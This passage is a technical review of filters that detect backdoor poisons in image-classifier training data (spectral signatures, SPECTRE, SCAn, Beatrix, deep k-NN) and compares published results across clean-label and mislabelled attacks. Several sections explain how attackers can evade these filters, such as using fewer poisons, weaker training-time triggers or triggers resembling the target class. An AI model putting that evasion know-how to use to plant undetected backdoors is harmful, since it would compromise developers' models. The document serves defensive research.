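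To see how a filter can fail, suppose a representation has two entries. Among clean images, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and differ from the clean images by 6 in the second entry, so the two groups are well separated in that entry.

| Scale of the two entries | Variance of the first entry | Variance of the second entry |
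|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 2.71 |
| Rescaled by the spread of the clean images | 1 | 2.71 |
| Rescaled by the spread of all the images | 1 | 1 |

On the original scale, the representations vary most along the first axis, which contains no information about the poisons. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation among the clean images, an operation called whitening, makes the second axis stand out. When entries vary together, whitening uses the whole covariance matrix. But the developer doesn't know which images are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the images hides the poisons again. *SPECTRE* therefore uses robust estimation to approximate the mean and covariance of the clean majority despite a limited share of outliers.

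The filter has five steps:

1. Centre the representations of a class and keep only their positions along the top k singular vectors. A reliable robust estimate needs far more images than there are dimensions, and in CIFAR-10 the representations had 4,096 entries but each class had only 5,000 images.
2. Estimate the mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ of the clean images, given an assumed share of poisons.
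3. Whiten every representation h in the class:

$$\tilde{h} = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h - \hat{\mu})$$

4. Compute the covariance $\tilde{\Sigma}$ of the whitened data, and score each image with

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^\top Q\,\tilde{h}}{\text{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma}-I)}{\|\tilde{\Sigma}\|_2-1}\right)$$

5. Remove the images with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons.

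The score in step 4 is a weighted squared length that gives more weight to directions with more variance than whitened clean data should have. With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In one test with 500 poisons, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 in the data, while filtering with α = 4 left none.

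The filter chooses k and finds the target class by trying different values of k on every class and taking the combination with the highest average score. It identified the right class in every attack with an ASR above 33%.

Whitening and robust covariance estimation both improved the filter. Of 125 single-pixel poisons, it removed none without whitening, 51 when whitening used an ordinary covariance estimate, and 124 when it used the robust one. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a theoretical case in which filtering fails both without whitening and with ordinary whitening. Ordinary whitening gives the data the same variance in every direction, so the top direction is effectively random. The accuracy guarantee for the robust estimator assumes that the clean data follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real representations may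 not.

### SCAn: comparing one class with the others

A source-specific backdoor makes poisons harder to separate. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) created one by adding two kinds of images containing the trigger to a traffic-sign dataset. Attack images came from one source class and had the target label, while cover images came from other classes and kept their correct labels. The network therefore had to learn that the trigger matters only on signs from the source class. When attack images made up 2% of the data and cover images 0.1%, the network gave the target label to 97.0% of triggered source images and 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

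At a setting that caught 95% of poisoned classes in this attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes, compared with none for an ordinary backdoor. The network's response depended on the content of the sign as well as the trigger, and the poisoned images mixed with the clean ones in feature space.

The filter that Tang and colleagues propose, SCAn, uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It models each representation as an identity, shared by the whole class, plus a variation:

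$$r = \mu_t + e$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of class t, and e covers things such as lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that e has the same bell-shaped distribution in every class. This is plausible for faces, which can all smile or turn sideways, and less obviously true of classes as different as frogs and trucks. The filter then works as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance S of the variation from a small set of clean images.
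2. Fit each class in the suspect data as a single group with one identity.
3. Fit it again as two groups with different identities but the same covariance S. The algorithm starts by assigning images to groups at random, then alternates between estimating the two identities and reassigning the images.
4. Measure how much better two groups fit than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\right]$$

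where $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the identity of the group that contains r.

5. Compare each class's result with those of the other classes, and flag it if

$$\frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}(J)} > e^2 \approx 7.39$$

In this cut-off, e is the mathematical constant. Two groups nearly always fit a little better than one, even in a clean class, so J means little by itself. The median absolute deviation, MAD, is the typical distance of a class's J from the median J. Using medians keeps one poisoned class from distorting the comparison.

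SCAn caught 95% of poisoned classes in the source-specific attack on traffic signs and wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones. It still worked when the clean images made up only 0.3% of the dataset. But with clean images equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. The comparison also fails if more than half of the classes are poisoned.

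### Beatrix: which features occur together

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The “Beatrix” Resurrections*, criticise SCAn for assuming normally distributed groups that differ only in their averages. About 60% of the individual features they tested were not normally distributed. Their method, Beatrix, also looks at how features occur together. Unlike the other filters, it is mainly designed to screen the images a classifier receives after deployment.

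A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to one feature at every position in the image. Suppose two channels are each active at one of two positions. In a clean image, they are active at the same position, with values (1, 0) and (1, 0). In a triggered image, they are active at different positions, with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each channel averages 0.5 in both images, so the averages don't distinguish the images. Multiplying the two channels' values at each position and adding the products gives 1 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one.

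The Gram matrix contains this sum for every pair of channels. Beatrix uses it in five steps:

1. For each image, arrange the activations in a matrix A with one row per channel, and compute

$$G^{p} = \left(A^{p}(A^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

for p from 1 to 9, where the powers and roots apply to each entry separately. Larger values of p give more weight to strong activations.

2. Using about 30 clean images per class, find the median and MAD of every entry in these matrices.
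3. Set a normal range for each entry, from 10 MADs below the median to 10 above it.
4. Score a new image by how far its entries fall outside the normal ranges for its predicted class, averaged over all entries.
5. Flag the image if its score exceeds a cut-off based on clean images, such as the value that 95% of them stay below.

With 512 channels, each image has almost 1.2 million entries. Thirty images are far too few to estimate how they all vary together, so Beatrix sets the range for each entry separately. To find the target class, it then compares the flagged and unflagged images within each class, using a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular distribution. It uses the same median rule as SCAn to flag classes with unusually large differences.

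Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1% against backdoors whose trigger differs for every image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged images that are poisons. In the main test, the attacker trained a trigger generator together with the classifier, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who can only supply data.

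### What each filter needs

| Filter | Assumed number or share of poisons | Clean images | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | None | The poisons stand out along the direction of greatest variation |
| Activation clustering | Only for the size rule | None, though they help set the silhouette threshold | The poisons are numerous or distant enough to form a cluster |
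| SPECTRE | Yes | None | The robust estimate describes the clean images well |
| SCAn | No | 0.3% to 10% of the dataset in tests | Variation is similar across classes, and most classes are clean |
| Beatrix | No | About 30 per class | The trigger changes the pattern of activations, and most classes are clean |

Developers seldom know how many poisons to expect. A developer who assumes 100 when there are 300 will remove at most 150 images from the target class, leaving at least half of the poisons even if the scores are perfect. Assuming too many is safer but removes more clean images.

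Clean images are also hard to guarantee, because reviewers seldom spot poisons with correct labels and faint triggers. The developer therefore needs images from a source that the attacker could not have reached. A few poisoned images among them may not matter, since SCAn still worked against the attack with cover images when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

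## Which correctly labelled poisons do the filters catch, and which do they miss?

A correct label is a poor guide to whether a representation-based filter will catch a poison. In published tests on networks trained from scratch, the filters usually removed most of the label-consistent attack's poisons but almost none of the Narcissus or Checkerboard poisons. For the hidden-trigger attack, spectral signatures removed 6% of the poisons in one study and 54% in another. The filters also missed many mislabelled poisons. The number of poisons and the way the victim trains the network often affected detection more than the labels did.

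### Hidden-trigger poisons in a frozen feature space

Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on ten pairs of classes, with a victim who trained only the last layer. In each pair, the target class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisons, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest outlier scores. They specified which class contained the poisons, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

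| Pairs of classes | Poisons removed, out of 100 | Clean images removed, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs | 0 | 135 |
| One pair | 8 | 127 |
| One pair | 55 | 80 |

Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons in each pair. The chance of catching none at random is less than one in ten million, yet the filter caught none in eight out of ten pairs. The poisons in those pairs must have scored systematically lower than many of the clean images. Because the filter removed only clean images there, it raised the poisons' share of the class from 11.1% to 13.1%.

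Even in the pair where the filter worked best, 45 poisons stayed in the data. Saha and colleagues don't give the attack success rate after filtering, but in their other tests 50 poisons produced an average success rate of 39.5%.

This is strong evidence that spectral signatures failed in this setting, but it doesn't show that the hidden trigger caused the failure. Saha and colleagues tried only this filter, and they did not run it on *BadNets* poisons with the same frozen network, so mislabelled poisons containing the trigger might have been just as hard to find.

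### Label-consistent poisons in a network trained from scratch

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) obtained nearly the opposite result with the label-consistent attack in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons, or 3% of the target class. They then applied four filters, retrained the network on the remaining images and averaged the results over three runs. They also counted how many poisons the filters removed when there were 300.

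| Filter | Share removed, 150 poisons | ASR after retraining, 150 poisons | Share removed, 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.6% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 94.4% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Activation clustering | 33.3% | 62.2% | 100% |
| SCAn | 66.7% | 32.9% | 100% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 1.6% | 100% |

SPECTRE stopped the attack while removing only 0.2% of the clean images. With 300 poisons, the number that Turner and colleagues needed for their faint trigger, every filter caught every poison. Using fewer poisons to avoid the filters also makes the backdoor less reliable.

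Qi and colleagues ran the same filters on five attacks with mislabelled poisons, again using 150. Spectral signatures removed between 53.8% and 98.0% of these, and only the *BadNets* poisons were easier to catch than the label-consistent ones. Activation clustering removed no poisons from two of the attacks.

The silhouette score measures separation more directly. Qi and colleagues computed it with full knowledge of which images were poisons, so it doesn't depend on whether a filter found the right groups. The label-consistent poisons scored 0.40, within the range of 0.26 to 0.47 for the five mislabelled attacks, so correct labels had not made them blend in with the clean images.

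These tests favour the defender. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisons. They also trained networks with and without data augmentation and reported the better result for each filter. A developer wouldn't know in advance which network to use, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

The evidence is weaker for two other clean-label attacks, the faint stripes of Barni and colleagues and the simulated reflections of Liu and colleagues. Qi and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training set with each and projected the representations of the target class onto two dimensions. The poisons formed visibly separate groups in both plots. But Qi and colleagues report no removal rates for these attacks, and such projections can make groups look more distinct than they are.

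In a study by Qi and colleagues, the poisons that best evaded the filters had wrong labels. The researchers designed two attacks that combine mislabelled poisons with images from other classes that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the mislabelled poisons in one attack and none in the other. The attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled poisons approached 1,000.

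### Why removing 94% of the poisons may not be enough

A backdoor depends on how many poisons remain, so the same removal rate can stop one attack and leave another working. If an attack needs m poisons and the attacker supplies N, the filter has to remove a share greater than

$$1 - \frac{m}{N}$$

If an attack needs 75 poisons to work, a filter must remove more than half of the poisons when the attacker supplies 150, but more than 85% when the attacker supplies 500. The number needed, m, is only a rough threshold, because the ASR rises gradually with the number of poisons. For Checkerboard, m can be as low as one, so a filter that removed 19 of 20 poisons could still leave a working backdoor.

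In the tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures left about eight label-consistent poisons per run, yet the ASR averaged 40.8%. That is surprisingly high, since Turner and colleagues achieved little with 20 poisons. The ASR may have varied widely between runs. If most of the roughly 25 remaining poisons were in one of the three runs, the backdoor could have survived there and nearly disappeared in the other two. The two research teams may also have used triggers of different strengths.

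The averages for activation clustering and SCAn also suggest that results varied widely between runs. Activation clustering would average a 33.3% removal rate if it caught every poison in one run and none in the other two. SCAn would average 66.7% if it caught every poison in two runs and none in the third. The ASRs fit this explanation. For activation clustering, two intact backdoors at 93.6% and one at about 1% average 63%, close to the reported 62.2%. For SCAn, one intact backdoor and two at about 2% average 33%, close to the reported 32.9%.

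Qi and colleagues don't list the individual runs, so this is an inference. It would explain why SCAn removed fewer poisons than spectral signatures on average but left a lower attack success rate. A developer filters a dataset only once, so they might get complete protection or none.

### Narcissus and the problem of small numbers

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared its new detection method with seven earlier ones, including spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and Beatrix, in 56 attack settings. The first set of tests used ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

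The four filters removed between 80.2% and 99.8% of 500 label-consistent poisons. They also removed between 69.8% and 99.4% of 500 poisons from Sleeper Agent, even though that attack hides its trigger. Retraining after each filter reduced Sleeper Agent's attack success rate from 76.7% to less than 9%.

Against the label-consistent attack, SPECTRE removed 99.8% of the poisons, leaving only one, but the reported attack success rate after retraining was still 100%. That is hard to believe, especially since spectral signatures left about 99 poisons and the success rate fell to 10.6%. Pan and colleagues don't explain the SPECTRE figure, which may be a mistake.

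With Narcissus, the attacker used only 25 poisons, and the filters did very badly:

| Filter | Poisons removed, out of 25 | Share of clean images removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 0.08% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 0 | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Activation clustering | 0 | 34.3% | 100% |
| Beatrix | 3 | 1.97% | 90.4% |

The other three earlier methods, which don't look for unusual representations, also found no poisons. Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to the Narcissus trigger, which acts like a natural feature of the target class. But they also repeated the test with 25 mislabelled poisons from *BadNets* and from Blended, an attack that overlays a faint picture on the whole image, and the results suggest that most of these filters would have missed such a small number of poisons anyway.

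| Filter | Narcissus poisons missed, out of 25 | *BadNets* poisons missed | Blended poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| SPECTRE | 25 | 23 | 25 |
| Activation clustering | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| Beatrix | 22 | 13 | 22 |

The results for Narcissus and Blended are identical, although every Blended poison has a wrong label. Spectral signatures removed only about 38 images from the whole dataset, so 25 poisons could be fairly unusual and still escape. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Narcissus poisons stand out less than others. Narcissus is dangerous to someone relying on these filters because its backdoor works with so few poisons.

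How well confusion training worked did depend on the trigger's design. This method, one of the three that don't look for unusual representations, missed only one *BadNets* poison and two Blended poisons, but it missed all 25 Narcissus poisons.

Several researchers, including Pan and Zeng, worked on both Narcissus and ASSET. They had a reason to look for cases where the older filters fail, but they also reported many where those filters worked.

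### When the victim starts from a pre-trained network

Pan and colleagues then tested the filters in transfer learning, with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They used the hidden-trigger attack against victims who trained only the last layer and Sleeper Agent against victims who fine-tuned all layers. The poisons made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which equals about half of the target class because both datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, have ten classes.

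These are the results for the hidden-trigger attack. Without a filter, its ASR was 56.4% on CIFAR-10 and 68.1% on STL-10.

| Filter | CIFAR-10: poisons removed | Clean images removed | ASR after | STL-10: poisons removed | Clean images removed | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.6% | 5.1% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 49.6% |
| Activation clustering | 41.6% | 34.4% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 56.3% |
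| SPECTRE | 74.4% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 46.4% | 3.9% | 31.3% |
| Beatrix | 89.6% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 89.2% | 13.5% | 8.9% |

Beatrix caught about nine in ten poisons on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, though on STL-10 it also removed more than an eighth of the clean images. Activation clustering did little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on STL-10, where it removed a larger share of the clean images than of the poisons.

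Spectral signatures did far better in the tests by Pan and colleagues than in those by Saha and colleagues, where they caught 63 of 1,000 poisons over the ten pairs. The two studies used different networks, and Pan and colleagues had ten classes instead of two and a much higher in-class poison rate. The studies don't show which of these differences mattered most. Because the results disagree, the earlier one can't be treated as a general property of the hidden-trigger attack.

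Sleeper Agent offers a better comparison between training from scratch and transfer learning, because Pan and colleagues tested it in both settings. Spectral signatures removed 87.6% of its poisons when the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 39.2% when the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, and 11.2% when it fine-tuned one on STL-10. SPECTRE removed 99.4%, 53.6% and 17.2% in the same three cases. Beatrix's removal rate varied much less, at 69.8%, 66.8% and 74.8%.

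After filtering and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent's attack success rate was at least 68.9% with each of the four filters. Beatrix removed two-thirds of the poisons, but more than enough remained for a backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because the poisons went from 10% of the target class to about half. A larger group is normally easier to find, but some filters assume that the poisons are a minority, which is barely true at this rate.

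Mislabelled poisons were also hard to find in transfer learning. When the victim trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 11.6% of the Blended poisons and 34.6% of the clean images, so removing images at random would have worked better. All four filters caught a smaller share of the Blended poisons than of the hidden-trigger poisons. The comparison is uneven because the Blended poisons made up 20% of the data and so outnumbered the clean images of the target class, but it still suggests that poisons that contain the trigger and have wrong labels can be hard to detect when the feature extractor is frozen.

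### Tests of Checkerboard in 2026

In the paper that introduced *Checkerboard*, Beatrix missed the attack on networks trained from scratch. With 20 poisons in CIFAR-10, the target class had an anomaly score of 1.30, below the cut-off of about 7.39. With 520 poisons in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the score was 0.53.

The ImageNet result is more informative than the CIFAR-10 one, because a group of only 20 poisons in CIFAR-10 might escape detection whatever its trigger looked like. On ImageNet, the poisons made up 40% of the target class, and Beatrix still didn't flag the class. A two-dimensional projection showed the poisons and clean images in somewhat different regions without a clear division, so the separation was apparently too small for Beatrix to detect.

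The paper also tests PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed for clean-label attacks, which tracks how each training image affects the network's weights instead of filtering by representation. On CIFAR-10, it caught one of the 20 poisons and wrongly flagged 73.8% of the clean images. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 15 poisons. As in most of the pairs that Saha and colleagues tested, the poisons looked less suspicious than the clean images.

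Checkerboard's inventors ran these tests and chose the number of poisons, the trigger strength and the datasets. They used the same settings as in their main attack experiments and followed the original Beatrix setup, so there is no sign they weakened the filter. But they had no reason to look for settings in which the filter catches their poisons. Xiang and colleagues likewise describe their own 2026 attack, InvLBA, as highly robust against current defences. Independent tests of either attack would be stronger evidence.

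### Results by attack and training regime

The percentages under each filter are the shares of the poisons that it removed.

| Source | Attack | What the victim trains | In-class poison rate | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Hidden-trigger, ImageNet pairs | Last layer | 11.1% | 6.3% | – | – | – | – |
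| Pan and colleagues | Hidden-trigger, CIFAR-10 | Last layer | About 50% | 53.6% | 41.6% | 74.4% | – | 89.6% |
| Pan and colleagues | Hidden-trigger, STL-10 | Last layer | About 50% | 25.6% | 8.4% | 46.4% | – | 89.2% |
| Pan and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, CIFAR-10 | All layers, pre-trained | About 50% | 39.2% | 57.2% | 53.6% | – | 66.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, STL-10 | All layers, pre-trained | About 50% | 11.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | – | 74.8% |
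| Pan and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 10% | 87.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% | – | 69.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 3% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | – |
| Qi and colleagues | Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 10% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 99.8% | – | 91.2% |
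| Pan and colleagues | Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 12.0% |
| *Checkerboard* | Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | All layers, from scratch | 0.4% | – | – | – | – | Class not flagged |
| *Checkerboard* | Checkerboard, 100 ImageNet classes | All layers, from scratch | 40% | – | – | – | – | Class not flagged |

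## Why do some correctly labelled poisons blend in while others stand out?

In the tests, the filters found most label-consistent poisons and missed many mislabelled ones, although Abbasi and colleagues repeat the common claim in their 2025 survey that clean-label and feature-collision attacks are "far harder to detect" than dirty-label ones. Whether poisons stand out depends less on their labels than on how far their representations lie from those of the clean images in their class, how much the clean images vary among themselves, and how many poisons there are.

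### How far the poisons must lie from the clean images

The spectral signatures method can detect the poisons only if the class's representations vary most along the line between the poisons' average and the clean images' average. If the poisons make up a share ε of the class and the two averages are a distance D apart, this gap adds ε(1−ε)D² to the variance along that line.

Suppose that ε is 1/9, as in Saha and colleagues' main experiments. The clean images have a variance of 9 along their main direction and 1 along a perpendicular direction, and the poisons have the same spread but are shifted along the perpendicular direction. The variance along the shift is then

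$$1 + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\,D^2 = 1 + \frac{8D^2}{81}$$

The variance along the shift exceeds 9 only if D, the distance between the two groups, is greater than 9. At a distance of 6, the groups hardly overlap, and a boundary halfway between them would put about one image in 740 on the wrong side. But the variance along the shift is then 4.6, so the filter scores the images along the main direction, where poisons and clean images look the same, and would do no better than removing images at random.

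The filter can also do worse when the poisons vary less than the clean images along the main direction. If the standard deviation is 1 for the poisons and 3 for the clean images, nearly all the highest scores belong to clean images, so removing the top 135 of 900 images would almost never catch a poison. This may be why Saha and colleagues' filter caught no poisons in eight of their ten pairs, although they don't report how widely the poisons were spread.

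With the same clean images, the distance at which the shift becomes the main direction depends heavily on the number of poisons:

| Poisons' share of the class | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 |
| 1% | 28 |
| 3% | 17 |
| 11.1% | 9 |
| 50% | 5.7 |

Poisons can blend in because the filter doesn't use a direction that separates them well from the clean images, or because the two groups really overlap. SPECTRE's rescaling of the feature space deals with the first problem, but it can't separate groups that overlap.

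Measurements by Tran and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula on a real network. Adding airplanes labelled "bird" moved the average representation of the bird class by 6.19 units. If they added 500 poisons to 5,000 clean images, the poisons' average was 11 times that distance, or 68 units, from the clean average, and the formula gives an added variance of about 384. This is larger than the clean birds' variance along their main direction, which was about 285 (the square of the singular value, divided by the number of images), and so agrees with the change of main direction they observed. For cars labelled "cat", the poisons added about 539, compared with 207 for the clean cats.

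With 250 poisons at the same distance, the variance in the direction of the shift would be about 300 for the bird images, only slightly more than the 285 for the clean images alone. The filter should then have difficulty detecting the poisons, which is consistent with one such test in which it failed to remove 57 of them.

### A frozen extractor does not amplify the trigger

Training on poisoned data normally strengthens the network's response to the trigger, which moves the poisons' representations away from those of the clean images. A frozen feature extractor isn't trained on the poisons, so each poison has the same representation as in an unattacked network. D therefore depends only on how the extractor already responds to the altered pixels.

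The best evidence comes from attacks that Pan and colleagues ran both ways on CIFAR-10. Poisons were 20% of the training data each time. They had wrong labels and contained the trigger, so neither correct labels nor a hidden trigger can explain the difference. The table gives the share of poisons each filter removed.

| Filter | Blended, trained from scratch | Blended, last layer only | *BadNets*, trained from scratch | *BadNets*, all layers of a pre-trained network |
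|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 97.7% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 21.6% |
| SPECTRE | 99.7% | 68.5% | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| Beatrix | 99.7% | 13.1% | 98.9% | 64.4% |

Every filter performed worse when the victim model started from a pre-trained network, and the drops were generally larger when the feature extractor stayed frozen. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning dataset was much smaller than the full training set, but the drops for the Blended attack were so large that freezing the extractor is the best-supported explanation.

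It doesn't explain everything about frozen networks, because hidden-trigger poisons were easier to find there than the Blended ones. SPECTRE's 68.5% also suggests that many of the Blended poisons were still separate from the clean images in directions that spectral signatures didn't use.

### Leaving the trigger out of the poisons probably matters less

Hidden-trigger poisons don't contain the trigger, but a filter that works with representations could still catch them, because the attack makes their representations match those of triggered images. If the match were perfect, the filter could not distinguish a hidden-trigger poison from a mislabelled *BadNets* poison in the same frozen feature space.

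Real poisons match triggered source images imperfectly, which can help the attacker hide them. Suppose that triggered source images lie 12 units from the clean target images in the worked example. Poisons that matched the source images exactly would raise the variance along the shift to 15.2, well above 9, and the filter would use the right direction. Poisons that got only halfway would raise it to 4.6, because halving the distance cuts the added variance to a quarter, and the filter would miss them. These poisons would also install a weaker backdoor.

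The evidence that leaving the trigger out of the poisons helps them blend in is weak. Saha and colleagues did not compare their poisons with *BadNets* poisons in their test. Sleeper Agent also hides its trigger, but the filters found most of its poisons after training from scratch. The small changes to the poisons' pixels were apparently enough for the network to represent them differently from ordinary images of the class.

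### A trigger that resembles the target class

A trigger like the one in Narcissus, which the attacker optimises to look like evidence for the target class, could produce a real overlap between poisoned and clean images. If the trigger strengthens features that clean images of the class also have, it moves the poisons along directions in which those images already vary. In the worked example, a move of 6 units along the main direction is only two standard deviations, so even the best boundary between the groups would put about 16% of each group on the wrong side.

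Pan and colleagues suggest that the triggers in correctly labelled poisons can overlap with natural features of the class. Confusion training provides some evidence for this, since it found nearly all of 25 mislabelled poisons but none of 25 from Narcissus. The defender adds clean images with random labels to the training data, which disrupts what the network learns about ordinary content. If the network still consistently assigns an image its given label, the image is suspicious, because the network must be relying on a trigger. But if the trigger overlaps with natural features, disrupting those features also makes the trigger harder to learn, so the poison is less likely to stand out.

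Another check, from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, flags images whose loss falls unusually fast early in training. It found 18 of 25 *BadNets* poisons, 6 of 25 Blended poisons and none of the Narcissus poisons. This fits the idea that the network learns the Narcissus trigger about as fast as it learns ordinary content.

These comparisons hold the number of poisons constant, so they show that trigger design affects those two methods. They don't show the same for representation-based filters, most of which missed such small groups whatever the trigger. Measuring D and the overlap for a few hundred Narcissus poisons would be a more direct test. A trigger can also blend in without resembling the target class. The Checkerboard pattern doesn't depend on the target class, yet Beatrix failed to flag a class in which 40% of the images contained it.

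### Small numbers of poisons

Spectral signatures tends to miss small groups of poisons because they add so little variance, but filters that rescale the feature space, such as SPECTRE, have less trouble with them. When Qi and colleagues reduced the number of mislabelled Blended poisons in CIFAR-10 from 150 to 50, or about 1% of the target class, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them. Retraining on the remaining data lowered the attack success rate from 69.7% to 8.7%. Qi and colleagues conclude that poisoning fewer images is not enough to hide an attack.

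In Pan and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE caught none of 25 Blended poisons. For this trigger, it may stop working somewhere between 50 and 25 poisons, but the tests at those two numbers used different networks and settings. A robust estimate of the clean images' spread is never exact, and so few poisons can add less variance than the error in that estimate.

### Why a visible trigger stands out after training from scratch

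Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation and describe them as heuristic and complementary. One is that the trigger's signal becomes dominant. A mislabelled poison shows an object from another class, so the network can give it the target label only if it responds more strongly to the trigger than to everything else in the picture. Only the poisons contain this strong signal, which separates them from the clean images.

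The other possibility is that the network learns a separate shortcut. It recognises clean images by their content and poisons by the trigger alone, which are practically two unrelated tasks. Training doesn't reward the network for giving similar representations to images it classifies by different rules.

Both explanations refer to wrong labels, but they apply just as well to the label-consistent attack, because its perturbations also force the network to respond strongly to the trigger. That strong response makes the trigger effective, but it also makes the poisons stand out. Without the perturbations, the poisons should be hard to find, but the backdoor mostly fails.

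An attacker can help poisons blend in by using a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. If the shift in feature space were proportional to the trigger's strength, poisons with a half-strength trigger would shift half as far as the test images and add a quarter as much variance as full-strength poisons. Narcissus amplifies its trigger about threefold at test time, so by this simplified reasoning its poisons would add about a ninth as much.

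### Shouldn't collision poisons look misplaced?

In a feature-collision attack, the attacker gives a picture of a dog the representation of a fish. The image is still labelled "dog", so it is easy to find among the fish if the defender compares it with other classes. Spectral signatures examines one class at a time, so it doesn't compare the image with the fish.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compared training images across classes in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each image, their method finds the k other training images with the closest representations. It removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among those k.

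They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that each aim to change the prediction for a single test image. In both tests, they trained the feature extractor on clean data before applying the filter, and counted only sets of poisons that would have succeeded without it. They used 16 sets of 50 poisons for feature collision and 102 sets of five for the convex polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues, which surrounds the test image with poisons.

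| Method | Collision poisons removed, out of 800 | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons removed, out of 510 | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 | 0.6% | 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the average of the class | 395 | 1.0% | 509 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 | 1.0% | 114 | 7.1% |

None of the attacks worked after deep k-NN filtered the data. The other two methods look for unusual images within each class, and both missed about half or more of the collision poisons. Measuring the distance from the class average worked nearly as well as deep k-NN against the polytope attack, so comparing classes isn't always necessary.

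The choice of k matters because poisons share a label and can vote for each other. With n poisons close together, k should be greater than 2n, so that the surrounding images from the other class outnumber them. The defender doesn't know n, but Peri and colleagues found that a k between one and two times the size of the largest class caught the poisons without removing too many clean images. The method became less reliable when the source class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, because its images could be outvoted, but duplicating them until the classes were equal in size solved the problem.

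### Would comparing neighbours stop a backdoor?

Peri and colleagues note that their method may be less effective when poisons don't cluster near another class. They didn't test it on backdoors, so what follows is inference.

Comparing an image's label with its neighbours' labels is most promising against hidden-trigger poisons. In the earlier two-dimensional example, clean source images were at (−1, 0) and clean target images at (1, 0). A poison that fully matches a triggered source image, at (−0.8, 1), is 1.0 from the clean source images and 2.1 from the clean target images. If nearby source images outnumbered the poisons, most of its neighbours would have a different label and the method would remove it. The halfway poison, at (0.1, 0.5), is 1.2 from the source images and 1.0 from the target images, so most of its neighbours would share its label and the method would keep it.

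Three conditions would therefore have to hold:

- The collisions must be close. Good collisions also make the strongest backdoor, so the method should at least catch the most harmful poisons.
- The poisons must not outnumber the source images. In the hidden-trigger attacks on 1,000 ImageNet classes, 600 or more poisons resembled a class of roughly 1,200 images, which leaves little room for a majority.
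- The neighbours must mostly come from one class. Guo and colleagues point out that most feature-collision attacks can only move images from a single source class, which helps the defender. If an attacker's poisons lay among images from several classes, the target label could still be the most common one without having a majority.

The defender also needs the same feature extractor that the victim freezes. With a different extractor, the feature collision may not exist, and the defender might keep a poison because its features lie among those of its own class.

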